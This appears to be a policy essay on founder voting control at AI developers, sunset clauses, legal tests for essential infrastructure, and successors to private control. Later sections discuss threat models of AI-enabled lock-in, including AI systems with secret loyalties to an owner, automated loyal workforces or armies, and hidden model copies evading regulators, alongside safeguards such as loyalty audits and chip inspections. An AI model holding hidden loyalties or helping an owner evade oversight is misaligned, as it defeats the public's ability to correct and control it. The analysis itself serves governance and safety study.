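OpenAI gives control to a foundation instead of using founder shares. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, which Stokel-Walker describes. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. No event in a founder's life, such as retirement or death, would end the foundation's control. However, these terms are harder to change quietly than the AGI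 clause was, because a public official negotiated them.

The foundation's independence is less certain than its legal powers. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem by having the chair of the safety committee serve only on the foundation's board.

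### Does founder control get worse with age?

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that founder control tends to become more costly over time. When a company goes public, its founder may understand the business better than anyone else. Twenty years later the market has changed, and the founder may have become less capable or an heir may have taken over. Founders also tend to sell shares as the years pass, so they bear less of the cost of their own mistakes.

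Bebchuk and Kastiel don't expect founders to give up control voluntarily when it stops being useful, because a founder with a small stake gets little of the benefit. Suppose Anthropic's founders own 2% of the company, and ending their control would make it worth $50 billion more. The founders would gain $1 billion. If they value control more than that, they will keep it, even though the other shareholders would be $49 billion better off without it. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose that unequal voting rights end after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them.

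In 2018, the office of Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tested the idea by comparing dual-class companies with and without a sunset clause. It looked at 157 companies that had floated over about 15 years. Seven or more years after flotation, the companies whose founders had permanent control traded at a significant discount to the others. This fits the theory, but the companies had chosen whether to have a sunset clause, and founders who accept one may be more confident or easier to work with. Many companies also fail or get bought within seven years, so the later comparison, which matters most, covers fewer companies.

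Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste studied a longer period, comparing dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of shares. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly when they went public, but after about six to nine years the average dual-class company was worth less than its counterpart, relative to its assets. This is probably the best evidence for a term of around seven years. But companies vary widely, so a date that suits the average one would end some excellent founders' control too early and leave some poor founders in control for too long.

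Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon similarly object in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019) that any fixed number of years is arbitrary, since a founder does not become less valuable on a particular anniversary. They also warn that founders might behave badly as the date approaches, for example by selling the company while they still can. British electricity companies had a comparable incentive to neglect their equipment towards the end of their term. Fisch and Solomon prefer triggers connected to the founder, such as death, departure or the sale of a large part of their stake. Anthropic's clause takes a similar form, but the loose limit on giving away shares makes it much weaker.

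Investors in technology companies have also done well under founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on companies that have gone public in the US since 1980. Over their first three years, dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with one class of shares trailed by 2.4 points. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public had more than one class.

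Ritter's figures don't contradict the case for a sunset, because they stop after three years, well before the discount appears in the other two studies. They also measure investors' returns, which may be normal even if investors expect founders to run a company badly, because investors then pay less for its shares at the start. And founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on extra votes, so their companies might have done just as well without the extra votes.

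All of this evidence concerns the value of shares. By that measure, a founder who made a model safer at the expense of profits would look worse than one who overcharged customers with nowhere else to go. The studies therefore help in judging whether investors should want a sunset, but are of little use in judging whether the public should.

### The mission argument

Anthropic gives a different reason for founder control. It says its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and it calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the company is expected to spend its first years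 on the stock market asking investors for patience.

The argument has some force for a frontier developer. Shareholders who want faster growth might press a company to release a model before it is safe, and the harm could fall on people who own no shares. Anthropic says it wanted to use its computing power for research and safety, so it has not built image and video generators. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model especially good at cybersecurity. A board that faced impatient shareholders every year might have made different choices.

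But Anthropic made both choices before its founders had any extra votes, so the examples don't show that the company needs founder control to keep to its mission, though it was private then and faced less pressure than it does now. Founder control doesn't guarantee that the company will keep to its mission either. If four of the seven founders came to care more about growth than safety, no outside shareholder could outvote them.

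The trust is supposed to deal with that danger by choosing most of the directors. But it has no authority over daily management or strategy, and Frazier could not find a clear statement in the prospectus of who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Mowshowitz believes the founders and employees can overrule the trust. If so, it is also weakest when the people running the company agree that the trust is wrong.

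According to Fortune's (2026) report on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, only three companies have ever given a guardian of their mission the power to override investors. One ended in "spectacular failure", another had already "melted down once", and the third was Anthropic. Three cases are too few to show that such arrangements generally fail, but OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman in 2023 and still lost its fight with him within days of doing so.

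Even if the mission argument is right, it supports control by these particular founders only while they remain committed and capable, and gives no reason to let them pass their votes to successors who had no part in building the company. The argument is also a weaker reason to reject a fixed term at Anthropic than at Meta. If the Class F share expired in November 2033, the trust, not shareholders, would still choose four of the seven directors. The founders would mainly lose their majority on general votes, which could matter a great deal if investors wanted to sell the company or change its charter.

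### Power returns to shareholders

An ordinary sunset on founders' shares transfers voting control to the other shareholders. Once a seven-year sunset takes effect, a pension fund that owns 1% of the company gets about 1% of the votes, but a hospital that cannot operate without the company's AI gets none unless it buys shares. The hospital might even pay higher prices, because the new majority may care more about profit than the founders did. People who want control to expire because society depends on AI therefore need more than the sunset that investors ask for.

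Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to weigh the interests of people affected by the company's conduct as well as those of investors. The trust is also meant to weigh the public's interests, but the public does not choose the trustees and cannot remove them.

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund and given it Class N shares amounting to about 5% of the company. The shares would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the flotation. They give the fund money to spend on the public, but they carry almost no votes, so the fund has almost no power over the models.

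Because the Class F share has no economic rights, a legislature could transfer such a share to a public body, instead of letting it disappear, without changing any investor's claim on profits. The founders could still argue that the votes were worth something and demand compensation. The public body would also need safeguards, because Anthropic has long worried that authoritarians might gain control of AI, and a government that held 50.1% of the vote could use it for its own purposes.

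## When AI counts as essential infrastructure

If private control over AI is to end once society depends on it, a court or regulator needs a way to tell when that has happened. Essential infrastructure means a service that others need to work or live and cannot practically replace or build themselves. At the end of 2026, AI is widely used, but most users could switch to another company's model. Existing law offers three tests, which differ in how they treat a service that is widely used but replaceable.

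### What a rival cannot build

In the early 1970s, a new company called MCI sent private business calls between cities by microwave. To reach its customers' offices, it needed local telephone lines, which belonged to AT&T's Bell System. AT&T refused some of the connections MCI wanted. It made others under a court order, then cut them off as soon as a higher court lifted the order.

In *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that AT&T broke antitrust law by refusing to connect MCI to its local telephone networks. The court set out four things a company must prove to get access to an "essential facility".

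| What the rival must prove | Bell's local lines | A frontier model at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A monopolist controls the facility | Bell controlled the lines MCI needed | Several companies sell frontier models |
| The rival cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it | A second network would have needed millions of miles of cable | Open-weight models match the leading closed ones after about four months, by Mozilla's estimate |
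| The monopolist has refused to let the rival use it | AT&T refused connections for some services | Developers sell access, but their terms forbid customers to build competing models with it |
| Sharing is feasible | AT&T had no good technical or business reason to refuse | Easy for access, risky for weights |

A claim against any one AI developer would probably fail on the first two points. MCI lost part of its case for a similar reason. It also wanted to connect to AT&T's long-distance lines, so that it could serve cities its own network didn't reach. The court rejected this claim because MCI built such lines itself and had not shown that duplicating AT&T's was impractical. A company that trains its own models would face the same difficulty in demanding access to a competitor's.

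The doctrine also protects competitors. A hospital that loses access to a model doesn't compete with the developer, so the test doesn't apply to its complaint.

The U.S. Supreme Court has never accepted the essential facilities doctrine. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), a law firm complained that Verizon, which ran local telephone lines in New York, was slow to fill orders from rival telephone companies. The Court rejected the claim and saw no need to either recognise or repudiate the doctrine. It worried that forced sharing would discourage both the owner and its rivals from building, and that judges would have to act as "central planners" who set prices and terms. It added that the chance to charge monopoly prices, "at least for a short period", encourages people to take risks. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024), a critical law review article,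 argues that the decision cast doubt on the doctrine's future.

The Court distinguished Verizon's case from earlier ones in which an owner had refused to sell a rival something it already sold to others, such as ski lift tickets. Verizon had not sold the parts of its network to anyone until Congress required it to. Access to a model through the developer's servers is like the lift tickets, and the model's weights are like the parts of Verizon's network. Even a court that accepted the doctrine would therefore be more willing to order a developer to provide access than to release the weights.

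The Court also thought the doctrine has no purpose where a regulator can already compel sharing, which is a reason to put a test for AI in a statute instead of leaving it to antitrust courts. Regulators can also be faster. MCI asked a court for help in November 1973, and the federal communications regulator ordered AT&T to make the connections the following year. The appeals court ruled almost a decade after MCI's first request.

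### The grain warehouses of Chicago

Public-utility law is older and requires less proof. In 1871, Illinois limited what large grain warehouses in Chicago could charge. Munn & Scott, which had built its warehouse in 1862, charged more than the limit and did not get the required licence. A court fined it $100. The firm argued that the law deprived it of property, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). The Court held that property becomes "affected with a public interest" when its owners use it in a way that affects the whole community, and that a legislature may then limit the price.

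Nine firms controlled the city's 14 warehouses, so Munn & Scott was not a monopolist. But the firms agreed on their prices every year, and grain from seven or eight states passed through their warehouses on its way east. The Court thought the warehouses together might amount to a "virtual" monopoly. It did not matter that the business was new, or that Munn & Scott had built its warehouse before the limit existed.

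This approach suits AI better than the MCI test because a legislature can regulate a group of companies without showing that any one of them is irreplaceable. The comparison is imperfect because the warehouses fixed prices together, whereas AI developers have been undercutting one another.

In his *Munn* dissent, Justice Field objected that the public has an interest in nearly every business, including clothing, books and housing. He was right that the public-interest test sets no clear limit. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case about milk prices, the Court gave up the idea that only a special class of businesses could face price controls. An American legislature therefore doesn't have to prove that AI is a utility before it regulates AI prices, though it generally has to leave owners a fair return. But the *Munn* test is nearly useless as a trigger for a sunset clause, because AI arguably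 affected the whole community within months of ChatGPT's launch, when hardly anyone depended on it.

Munn also let owners escape regulation by closing the business. Someone else can buy a closed warehouse, but if a developer withdraws a model, the customer may have nothing left to use. Rules for AI would therefore need a duty to continue the service. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes duties of this kind for critical public services in return for government support such as money or computing power. He would also have companies deposit essential model infrastructure with a third party.

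### Counting users in Europe

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) relies on numbers. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that provide certain listed services, including search engines and cloud computing. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, sets out the usual thresholds:

- **Size:** yearly turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year.
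- **Reach:** 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- **Durability:** the company has met the thresholds consistently over three years.

ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). That is more than three times the Digital Markets Act's user threshold and about a third of the EU's population. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. OpenAI now has to assess risks, undergo audits and give access to data. These duties address the harm a service may do, not its owner's market power.

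ChatGPT is not a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act. The European Commission can't designate an AI service unless it fits a listed category, such as search engine, browser or virtual assistant, according to a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics. The Commission could try to treat ChatGPT as a search engine, though its search function may be too new to have met the Act's thresholds for the required three years.

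The law's first review left this gap open. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* concluded that the DMA was "fit for purpose" but named AI and cloud computing as areas that needed particular attention. The DMA then covered seven gatekeepers with 23 listed services, none of them a chatbot or cloud service. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that the Commission decided not to add generative AI to the list. Reviews take place every three years, so the next is due in 2029.

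The thresholds also missed cloud computing, even though it was on the list from the start. Cloud providers sell mostly through contracts with organisations, which makes individual users hard to count, so the European Commission had to open a special investigation into lock-in, switching costs and market position. On December 8, 2026, it announced in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure were the first cloud gatekeepers. They have six months to comply with duties that include letting customers move their data and switch between software services. A breach can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

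The European Commission can withdraw gatekeeper status. A European Parliament resolution (2026) cites the Commission's April 2025 decision to withdraw it from Facebook Marketplace. Meta had owned Marketplace throughout, so the decision only ended Meta's extra duties. If designation had transferred ownership to a successor, it would have been harder to reverse.

### A city needs bread, not one bakery

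AI as a whole can be essential even if no single developer is, just as a city that needs bread can lose any one bakery as long as the others can bake enough.

It is uncertain how much society depends on AI as a whole. The European Commission reports that almost two-thirds of people aged 16 to 24 in the EU actively use generative AI, but a student who uses it every day may manage well without it. It would be more useful to know how long schools, hospitals and tax offices would need to resume their work after losing it, but nobody seems to have measured this. The brief withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026 was a natural experiment in replacing one developer, and a study of what its customers did would be valuable.

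If a sunset applies only to firms that are individually essential, it might never take effect, even if society depends completely on AI. Suppose three developers each serve a third of a country's hospitals, and any hospital could switch developers within six months. The hospitals could not work without AI, but no single developer is essential, so all three keep control indefinitely. A sunset triggered by dependence on the industry as a whole would apply too broadly, because even a company founded last year that nobody relies on would lose control of its AI.

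A legislature could combine the two by imposing some basic duties on every large developer once AI as a whole became essential, and considering ending private control only for a developer that customers could not replace. To judge whether customers could replace a developer, a regulator would have to look at more than the quality of rival models.

Rivals' spare capacity matters too. Suppose the leading developer handles 40% of all AI use, and its rivals could expand by a tenth at short notice. If the leader shut down, the rivals could take on only another 6% of total use, leaving 34% with no provider, even if their models were just as good.

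A customer that needs six months to switch providers but gets 30 days' notice, as under Anthropic's commercial terms, could be without service for five months. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, points out that individuals who switch also lose the history and corrections they have built up with a company's AI. She wants people to be able to take these with them, as they do with a phone number.

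### The bottleneck may be underneath the models

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for utility-style rules in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications, and find that a few companies dominate several of them. A company that controls one layer can favour its own business in the next. They would borrow remedies from the law of railways, telephones and other networks, such as requiring a company to serve all customers on equal terms or barring it from a neighbouring layer. They also support public alternatives.

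One objection is that competition already disciplines developers. Mozilla's figures show that they have cut prices steeply, which a protected monopoly would be unlikely to do. Regulation could even reduce competition, as it did when Congress let AT&T buy its rivals. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns against safety rules "locking today's industry structure into law". Although OpenAI has an obvious interest in light regulation, the danger it describes is real.

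For models, the reply is convincing as long as rivals and open-weight developers keep up. It is less convincing for the layers below, because rivals need computing power to keep up. AWS has about 28% of the world cloud market, Azure 21% and Google 14%, according to Kirkwood. European providers had only 15% of the European market in 2024. The Commission found that proprietary features make it hard for customers to leave AWS and Azure, and that heavy investment in AI is reinforcing this. According to Stanger, the large cloud companies will spend an estimated $700 billion on new infrastructure this year, which few newcomers could match.

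A hospital that downloads an open-weight model no longer depends on the model's developer, but it still depends on Microsoft if it runs the model on Azure. An outage at Microsoft from November 12 to 14, 2026, affected government services, healthcare, schools and police. Some users could avoid the cloud. In May, Nvidia and Microsoft announced a laptop chip that can run a model with 120 billion weights, which is large enough for many everyday tasks but not for the most demanding ones.

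Even AWS, with 28% of the market, would be hard to call a monopolist, so the MCI test might not cover it either. The companies that come closest to being irreplaceable are TSMC and ASML in the chip supply chain, and they have little say over what AI models do. A US sunset that applied only to irreplaceable companies could therefore miss every AI developer and single out two foreign suppliers instead.

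### Duties or an end to control

Under all three tests, the owner usually keeps the property but takes on a duty. Illinois capped the warehouses' prices, AT&T had to connect MCI's calls, and Amazon has to help its cloud customers leave. In Munn, the Court stressed that the state was not trying to make the owners give the public a share of their property.

Legal duties on the provider would be enough for most customers. A hospital needs its AI to keep working, at a price it can afford, and needs plenty of warning before any change. A regulator can require that without finding a successor to run the company. Governments can also treat something as essential without restricting its owner. The UK classes data centres as critical national infrastructure, which mainly means that it wants to protect them.

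Duties of access and fair pricing do much less to limit a developer's power to decide how its models behave. If four people can change a model's output for a billion users, a lower price may only increase the number of users they affect. OpenAI accepts that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", yet the same document would leave developers to decide whether to release a model after a government evaluation. Someone who objects to that arrangement has a case for ending private control whether or not AI is essential, so essential status would be a poor trigger for ending it.

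The DMA's sequence is a sensible model. The Commission starts by imposing duties on a gatekeeper, and if the gatekeeper systematically breaks them, it can impose stronger remedies, including changes to the company's structure. Under the same approach, a company would lose control of its AI only after it had shown it would not share access fairly, not simply because it had become popular.

### By the time the test is met

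An owner becomes essential when others can no longer replace it, which is also when it is hardest to remove. Regulators who test for essential status therefore tend to identify such an owner late. AWS and Azure had led the European market for nearly two decades before the Commission designated them, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). AT&T had already lost its monopoly once and recovered by the time MCI challenged it, and an AI company would have its own ways to resist.

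The procedure adds further delay. The cloud investigations began in November 2025, and the new duties will apply from June 2027, almost 19 months later. If Mozilla's trend continues, leading models will by then complete tasks about ten times as long as they could when the investigations began. A regulator that investigated an AI developer at the same speed would base its decision on outdated information about the market.

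Lower thresholds would catch companies sooner but would also catch some that were about to lose their lead anyway. That mistake does little harm if the company only has to let customers take their data elsewhere, but much more if it loses control of its AI. The DMA makes some use of this difference by letting the Commission designate a company that is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be, and impose only a shorter list of duties, which can include data portability.

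A legislature could also shift the burden of proof to the developer. It could set an end date in advance, as Parliament did for electricity in 1882, and let the developer postpone it by showing that its customers could still leave. The evidence could come from an annual drill in which a sample of hospitals and government offices ran on a rival's model for a week. The drills would cost money and cause some disruption, but they would also give the customers practice at switching.

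## How early control could outlast a time limit, and what would prevent it

A time limit on control over AI works only if the developer still has to obey it when the date arrives. Before then, the developer could persuade legislators to postpone the date, build a lead that no longer depends on the expiring right, or hide its best models from regulators. With capable enough AI, it might eventually be able to resist an order to hand over control. There is plenty of evidence that owners can get such dates postponed, but almost none yet about AI systems defending their owner against such an order.

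### Moving the date

The US Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights only for "limited Times". In 1790 the term was 14 years, renewable once. Congress lengthened it in 1831, 1909 and 1976, the last time to a maximum of 75 years for works already published. In October 1998, about two months before works from 1923 were due to become free to copy, Congress added 20 years to the term for existing works as well as new ones.

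Eric Eldred, who published old books online for free, argued that a copyright term isn't limited if Congress can keep extending it. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected his argument 7–2. The majority held that a term is limited as long as it has an end, and pointed out that Congress had also applied its earlier extensions to existing works.

In his dissent, Justice Breyer calculated what the extra 20 years were worth to someone writing a new book. A 1% chance of earning $100 a year for 20 years, starting 75 years from now, is worth less than seven cents today. At the discount rate that figure implies, about 7%, the extra years are worth about $1,060 to the owner of an old book that still earns $100 a year and is about to lose its copyright. So the extension did almost nothing to encourage new books, but it gave the owners of old successes a strong reason to lobby for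 it. An AI developer near the end of its term would have the same reason to lobby for an extension, with far more money at stake.

Congress did not extend copyright again after 1998, and works from 1923 entered the public domain in January 2019. The film and music industries don't seem to have pushed hard for another extension. They would have faced stronger opposition than in 1998, since internet companies and their users had defeated an online piracy bill in 2012. A time limit on AI might gain similar defenders if old models became available one at a time, because businesses that relied on the models already released would want later ones released too.

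AI companies may have better tools for lobbying than film studios had. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that they could use their models to sway public opinion. He cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Still, he considers company influence reversible, unlike many of the other changes that could stop governments from restraining AI.

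### A lead that grows by itself

A developer can use today's model to help build the next one. If better models speed up research, the leading company may pull further ahead without hindering its rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this with two groups that follow the same growth curve, one of them one unit of time ahead. If both grew exponentially, with size e^t at time t, the leader would always be about 2.7 times as large. But if the growth rate itself rose, with size e^(t²), the leader would be about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2.

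Unlike the groups in this example, AI companies constantly learn from each other. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that needs $90 billion of computing today would need $10 billion in two years. Barnett worries that this will put dangerous models within more people's reach, but it also makes a private monopoly harder to keep.

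The small gap between closed and open-weight models suggests that no developer has yet gained a lead that sustains itself, at least among released models. That could change if AI does more of the research. Methods spread partly because researchers change jobs, and fewer would spread this way if the work were done by AI systems kept inside each company.

A leader can also use a temporary advantage to gain lasting ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, sign exclusive deals, file huge numbers of patents or shape regulation in its favour. Like the network Bell built while its patents lasted, these advantages would outlast a time limit on the technology.

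### Models that outsiders cannot see

Regulators can find a large data centre, but they can't tell from outside what is running in it. Barnett notes that a frontier model might need 10,000 or 100,000 advanced chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A developer could evade a time limit by hiding a model or by keeping a copy of it. A regulator can't demand a model it has never heard of, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that until recently, governments learned about most new models when the companies announced them. If the law requires a developer to stop using a model, the developer can delete one copy and keep another. A successor who takes over the model can confirm that it has received it, but not that the developer has kept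 no copy. Barnett says that verifying the deletion of weights is an unsolved problem, because ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips.

Developers do withhold models. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected companies and organisations, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic announced the model publicly, but a company trying to escape a time limit would have reason to keep its model secret.

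### Workers and guards who never refuse

Owners currently depend on people who can stop cooperating. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman, and the board reinstated him. The staff helped an executive in that case, but employees could also refuse to help an owner who defied a court. Their refusal would matter much less if obedient AI systems did most of the work.

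MacAskill and Moorhouse make this argument mainly about governments. Even a dictator needs officials and soldiers, who may desert, but an automated army and bureaucracy could be completely loyal. They think a company at the technological frontier might even build its own military force. The loyalty could also be secret. *Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of ways power could become permanent, discusses AI systems with hidden objectives that favour a particular person or group.

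In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude that an institution with AGI and overwhelming economic and military power could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. They explain that institutions usually change because their leaders die, their successors want different things or outsiders defeat them. AI systems don't age, and a digital record of their goals can be copied and checked for errors. If a later system's goals seemed to have drifted, the institution could compare it with a stored original.

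A company's founders might use the same technology to enforce a promise, by instructing AI systems to uphold a charter that nobody, including the founders, can amend. A legislature could use such systems to enforce a sunset clause, but then nobody could correct the clause if it were badly written.

All of this requires an owner whom no government can overpower and AI that reliably does what that owner wants, which developers can't yet guarantee. *Here Are The Pathways* describes the threat of an AI-enabled coup as newly formulated, with little empirical work behind it. The threat is a reason to act early, though it doesn't describe any existing company.

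### Why removal may stay possible

Sceptics can point out that governments still easily overrule AI companies. When the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the company complied. The Cairo Review reports that Amazon Web Services, which Anthropic depends on for computing, apparently alerted officials to a way around the model's safeguards. A developer that needs another company's data centres would struggle to hide from the state or fight it.

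The Cairo Review expects US control to tighten in stages. The government would begin with reporting and testing, then attach conditions to some training runs and releases, and then bring selected models into secure government facilities. It would take over a company only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. China's government already has so many ways to steer its developers that it rarely needs to take one over.

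Competition offers further protection. A customer who dislikes the leading developer can switch, and a rival can hire the leader's staff. As long as both remain true, a court order against one company has a good chance of working.

However, a government that can remove an owner may not want to, as when the Defense Department opposed a breakup of Bell. The Cairo Review predicts that if AI becomes central to military operations, the state will demand guaranteed access and the right to override the developer. Once it has those, it may prefer to keep the owner in place. Public dependence on the AI would also push politicians to keep the owner.

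### A term between recovery and lock-in

For a time limit to repay investors and also prevent permanent control, it must satisfy two conditions:

recovery period < term < time to lock-in

This example reuses the $100 billion project that would earn $30 billion a year if it succeeded, with investors who discount the future at 10%. The times to lock-in below are invented.

| Circumstances | Recovery period | Time to lock-in | Terms that work |
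| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success is certain | 4.1 years | 8 years | Between 4.1 and 8 years |
| Success is as likely as failure | 11 years | 8 years | None |
| Same odds, but lock-in is slower | 11 years | 20 years | Between 11 and 20 years |
| Same odds, but the government pays $40 billion of the cost | 5.1 years | 8 years | Between 5.1 and 8 years |

With even odds and lock-in after eight years, no term is both long enough for investors and short enough for everyone else. Public money can make such a term possible again by reducing how much investors have to recover.

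Nobody knows when lock-in would occur. Barnett argues that there is no clear point of no return and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. If lock-in is equally likely at any time between five and 25 years from now, an 11-year term has a 30% chance of ending too late. A legislature can't rely on a trigger that takes effect just before lock-in, so it has to decide how large a risk to accept.

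Investors need to recover their money, but lock-in depends on who has power. A law could therefore end the founders' voting majority after five years and still let shareholders collect profits for 11 years or longer, much as Intelsat capped Comsat's votes but not its return. Investors would be less confident about future profits because someone else would be running the company, but this would cost them far less than losing the business. Giving each model a separate term would not help prevent lock-in, because the company's overall lead could still become permanent.

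If no suitable term exists, a legislature can impose conditions from the start instead of an end date. It could limit the share of advanced chips one company may control, require equal access for customers, and give an outside body a veto over a few decisions, such as changes to whose instructions the models follow. These conditions would reduce profits, but investors would not face a deadline. In the even-odds example, permanent control is worthwhile if successful projects earn at least $20 billion a year, so the conditions could cost $10 billion a year before investors refused to invest. Nobody would have to take control from a much stronger company later, though someone must still be able to enforce the conditions.

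### Which safeguards block which routes

Jefferson's remedy, letting laws lapse unless legislators renew them, doesn't stop a developer that can persuade legislators to extend its control. Copyrights already expired by default when their owners got 20 more years in 1998. A better rule would apply any extension only to models trained after it passes. Under that rule, the owner of the old book in Breyer's example would have had no $1,060 to lobby for, and a new author would have gained seven cents.

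A later legislature could repeal that rule as well, so the strongest protection against lobbying is to require a third party's consent to any change. Microsoft and OpenAI could drop the AGI clause because nobody else had to agree. An AI developer's time limit could be part of a treaty with the countries that supply its chips, or of an agreement with a state attorney general. But a third party with a veto might also block sensible changes, such as extra time for a company whose investment took unusually long to pay off.

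Reducing control gradually shows whether a developer will comply while others can still force it to. Suppose founders have 60% of the votes and lose four percentage points a year. They lose their majority in the third year and still have 20% after ten. If the law instead took away all their extra votes in year ten, they would keep their majority until then, and nobody would know beforehand whether they meant to comply. Smaller steps also reduce the incentive to neglect investment just before a deadline. But they do little about a lead that renews itself unless they apply to the company's power as a whole.

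Inspection is the main safeguard against hidden models. Belfield would have developers notify the government before large training runs. This notice would also give a time limit a starting date, even if the company never released the model. Auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The test would not show auditors the content of the work. A company that refused to take part could lose access to large numbers of advanced chips. Barnett adds protection for whistleblowers and the option of permanent on-site inspectors, like those at nuclear power stations.

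These checks depend on frontier training remaining large and expensive. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers no longer needed to gather so many chips in one place, either because methods improved or because training could be spread across many sites. The checks also work better for training than for the quiet use of an existing model.

Safeguards against loyal AI have to be in place well before the expiry date. *Here Are The Pathways* recommends audits for secret loyalties and tighter security during training. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries and give many parties access to frontier AI. Spreading out data centres conflicts with Barnett's advice to keep chips in a few large, easily monitored ones. Concentration makes cheating easier to detect, but it also gives more power to anyone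 who seizes those data centres. One compromise would be a few large sites under different governments, each with foreign inspectors.

Naming a successor in advance removes an excuse for delay. If a body with staff, money and secure computers has spent two years preparing to run the system, the developer can't argue that nobody is ready when the time limit expires.

### Choosing a successor

| Successor | Main advantage | Main danger |
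| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders | They already exist and can elect new directors | People who depend on the AI but own no shares have no say |
| Open competition | Nobody inherits the owner's power | Published weights can't be recalled, and few companies can afford to train new models |
| National government | It can enforce its decisions, and voters may be able to replace it | It would combine AI with an army and police |
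| International body | No single country is in charge | Members may deadlock, or take too long to create it |
| Public fund | It can spread the profits widely | Someone still has to cast its votes |

Once the time limit ends, open competition is the best arrangement for safe models that many companies can run, because it needs no new authority that could itself become permanent.

Transferring control to a national government could make the concentration of power much worse. An AI company can overcharge people or cut them off, but a government can also arrest them, and it writes the laws that are supposed to limit its own power. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic could refuse because it was a private company. If the government had owned it, the objection would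 have had to come from inside the government.

Voters can remove an elected government, a power that customers don't have over a company's founders. But elections are a reliable check only if officials don't use AI to avoid losing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse list "self-coups", in which people already in office seize more power than the law allows, among the dangers. Handing a frontier developer to a president or prime minister may create a greater risk of lock-in than leaving it with founders whom the state can still regulate.

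An international body would avoid putting one government in charge. Belfield proposes an agency to inspect frontier AI, and a partnership between the US, its allies and companies. The partnership would eventually take over the largest training runs. Access to advanced chips would be the reward for joining. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, so if lock-in takes eight years, governments would have to begin before year seven.

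### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that would transfer half of every large AI company to a public fund. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the fund. The fund would receive half of each class of shares, including those with extra votes, so a founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%. If the company issued more shares later, it would have to give the fund enough of them to keep its half.

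*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund's value each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Sanders conceded that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

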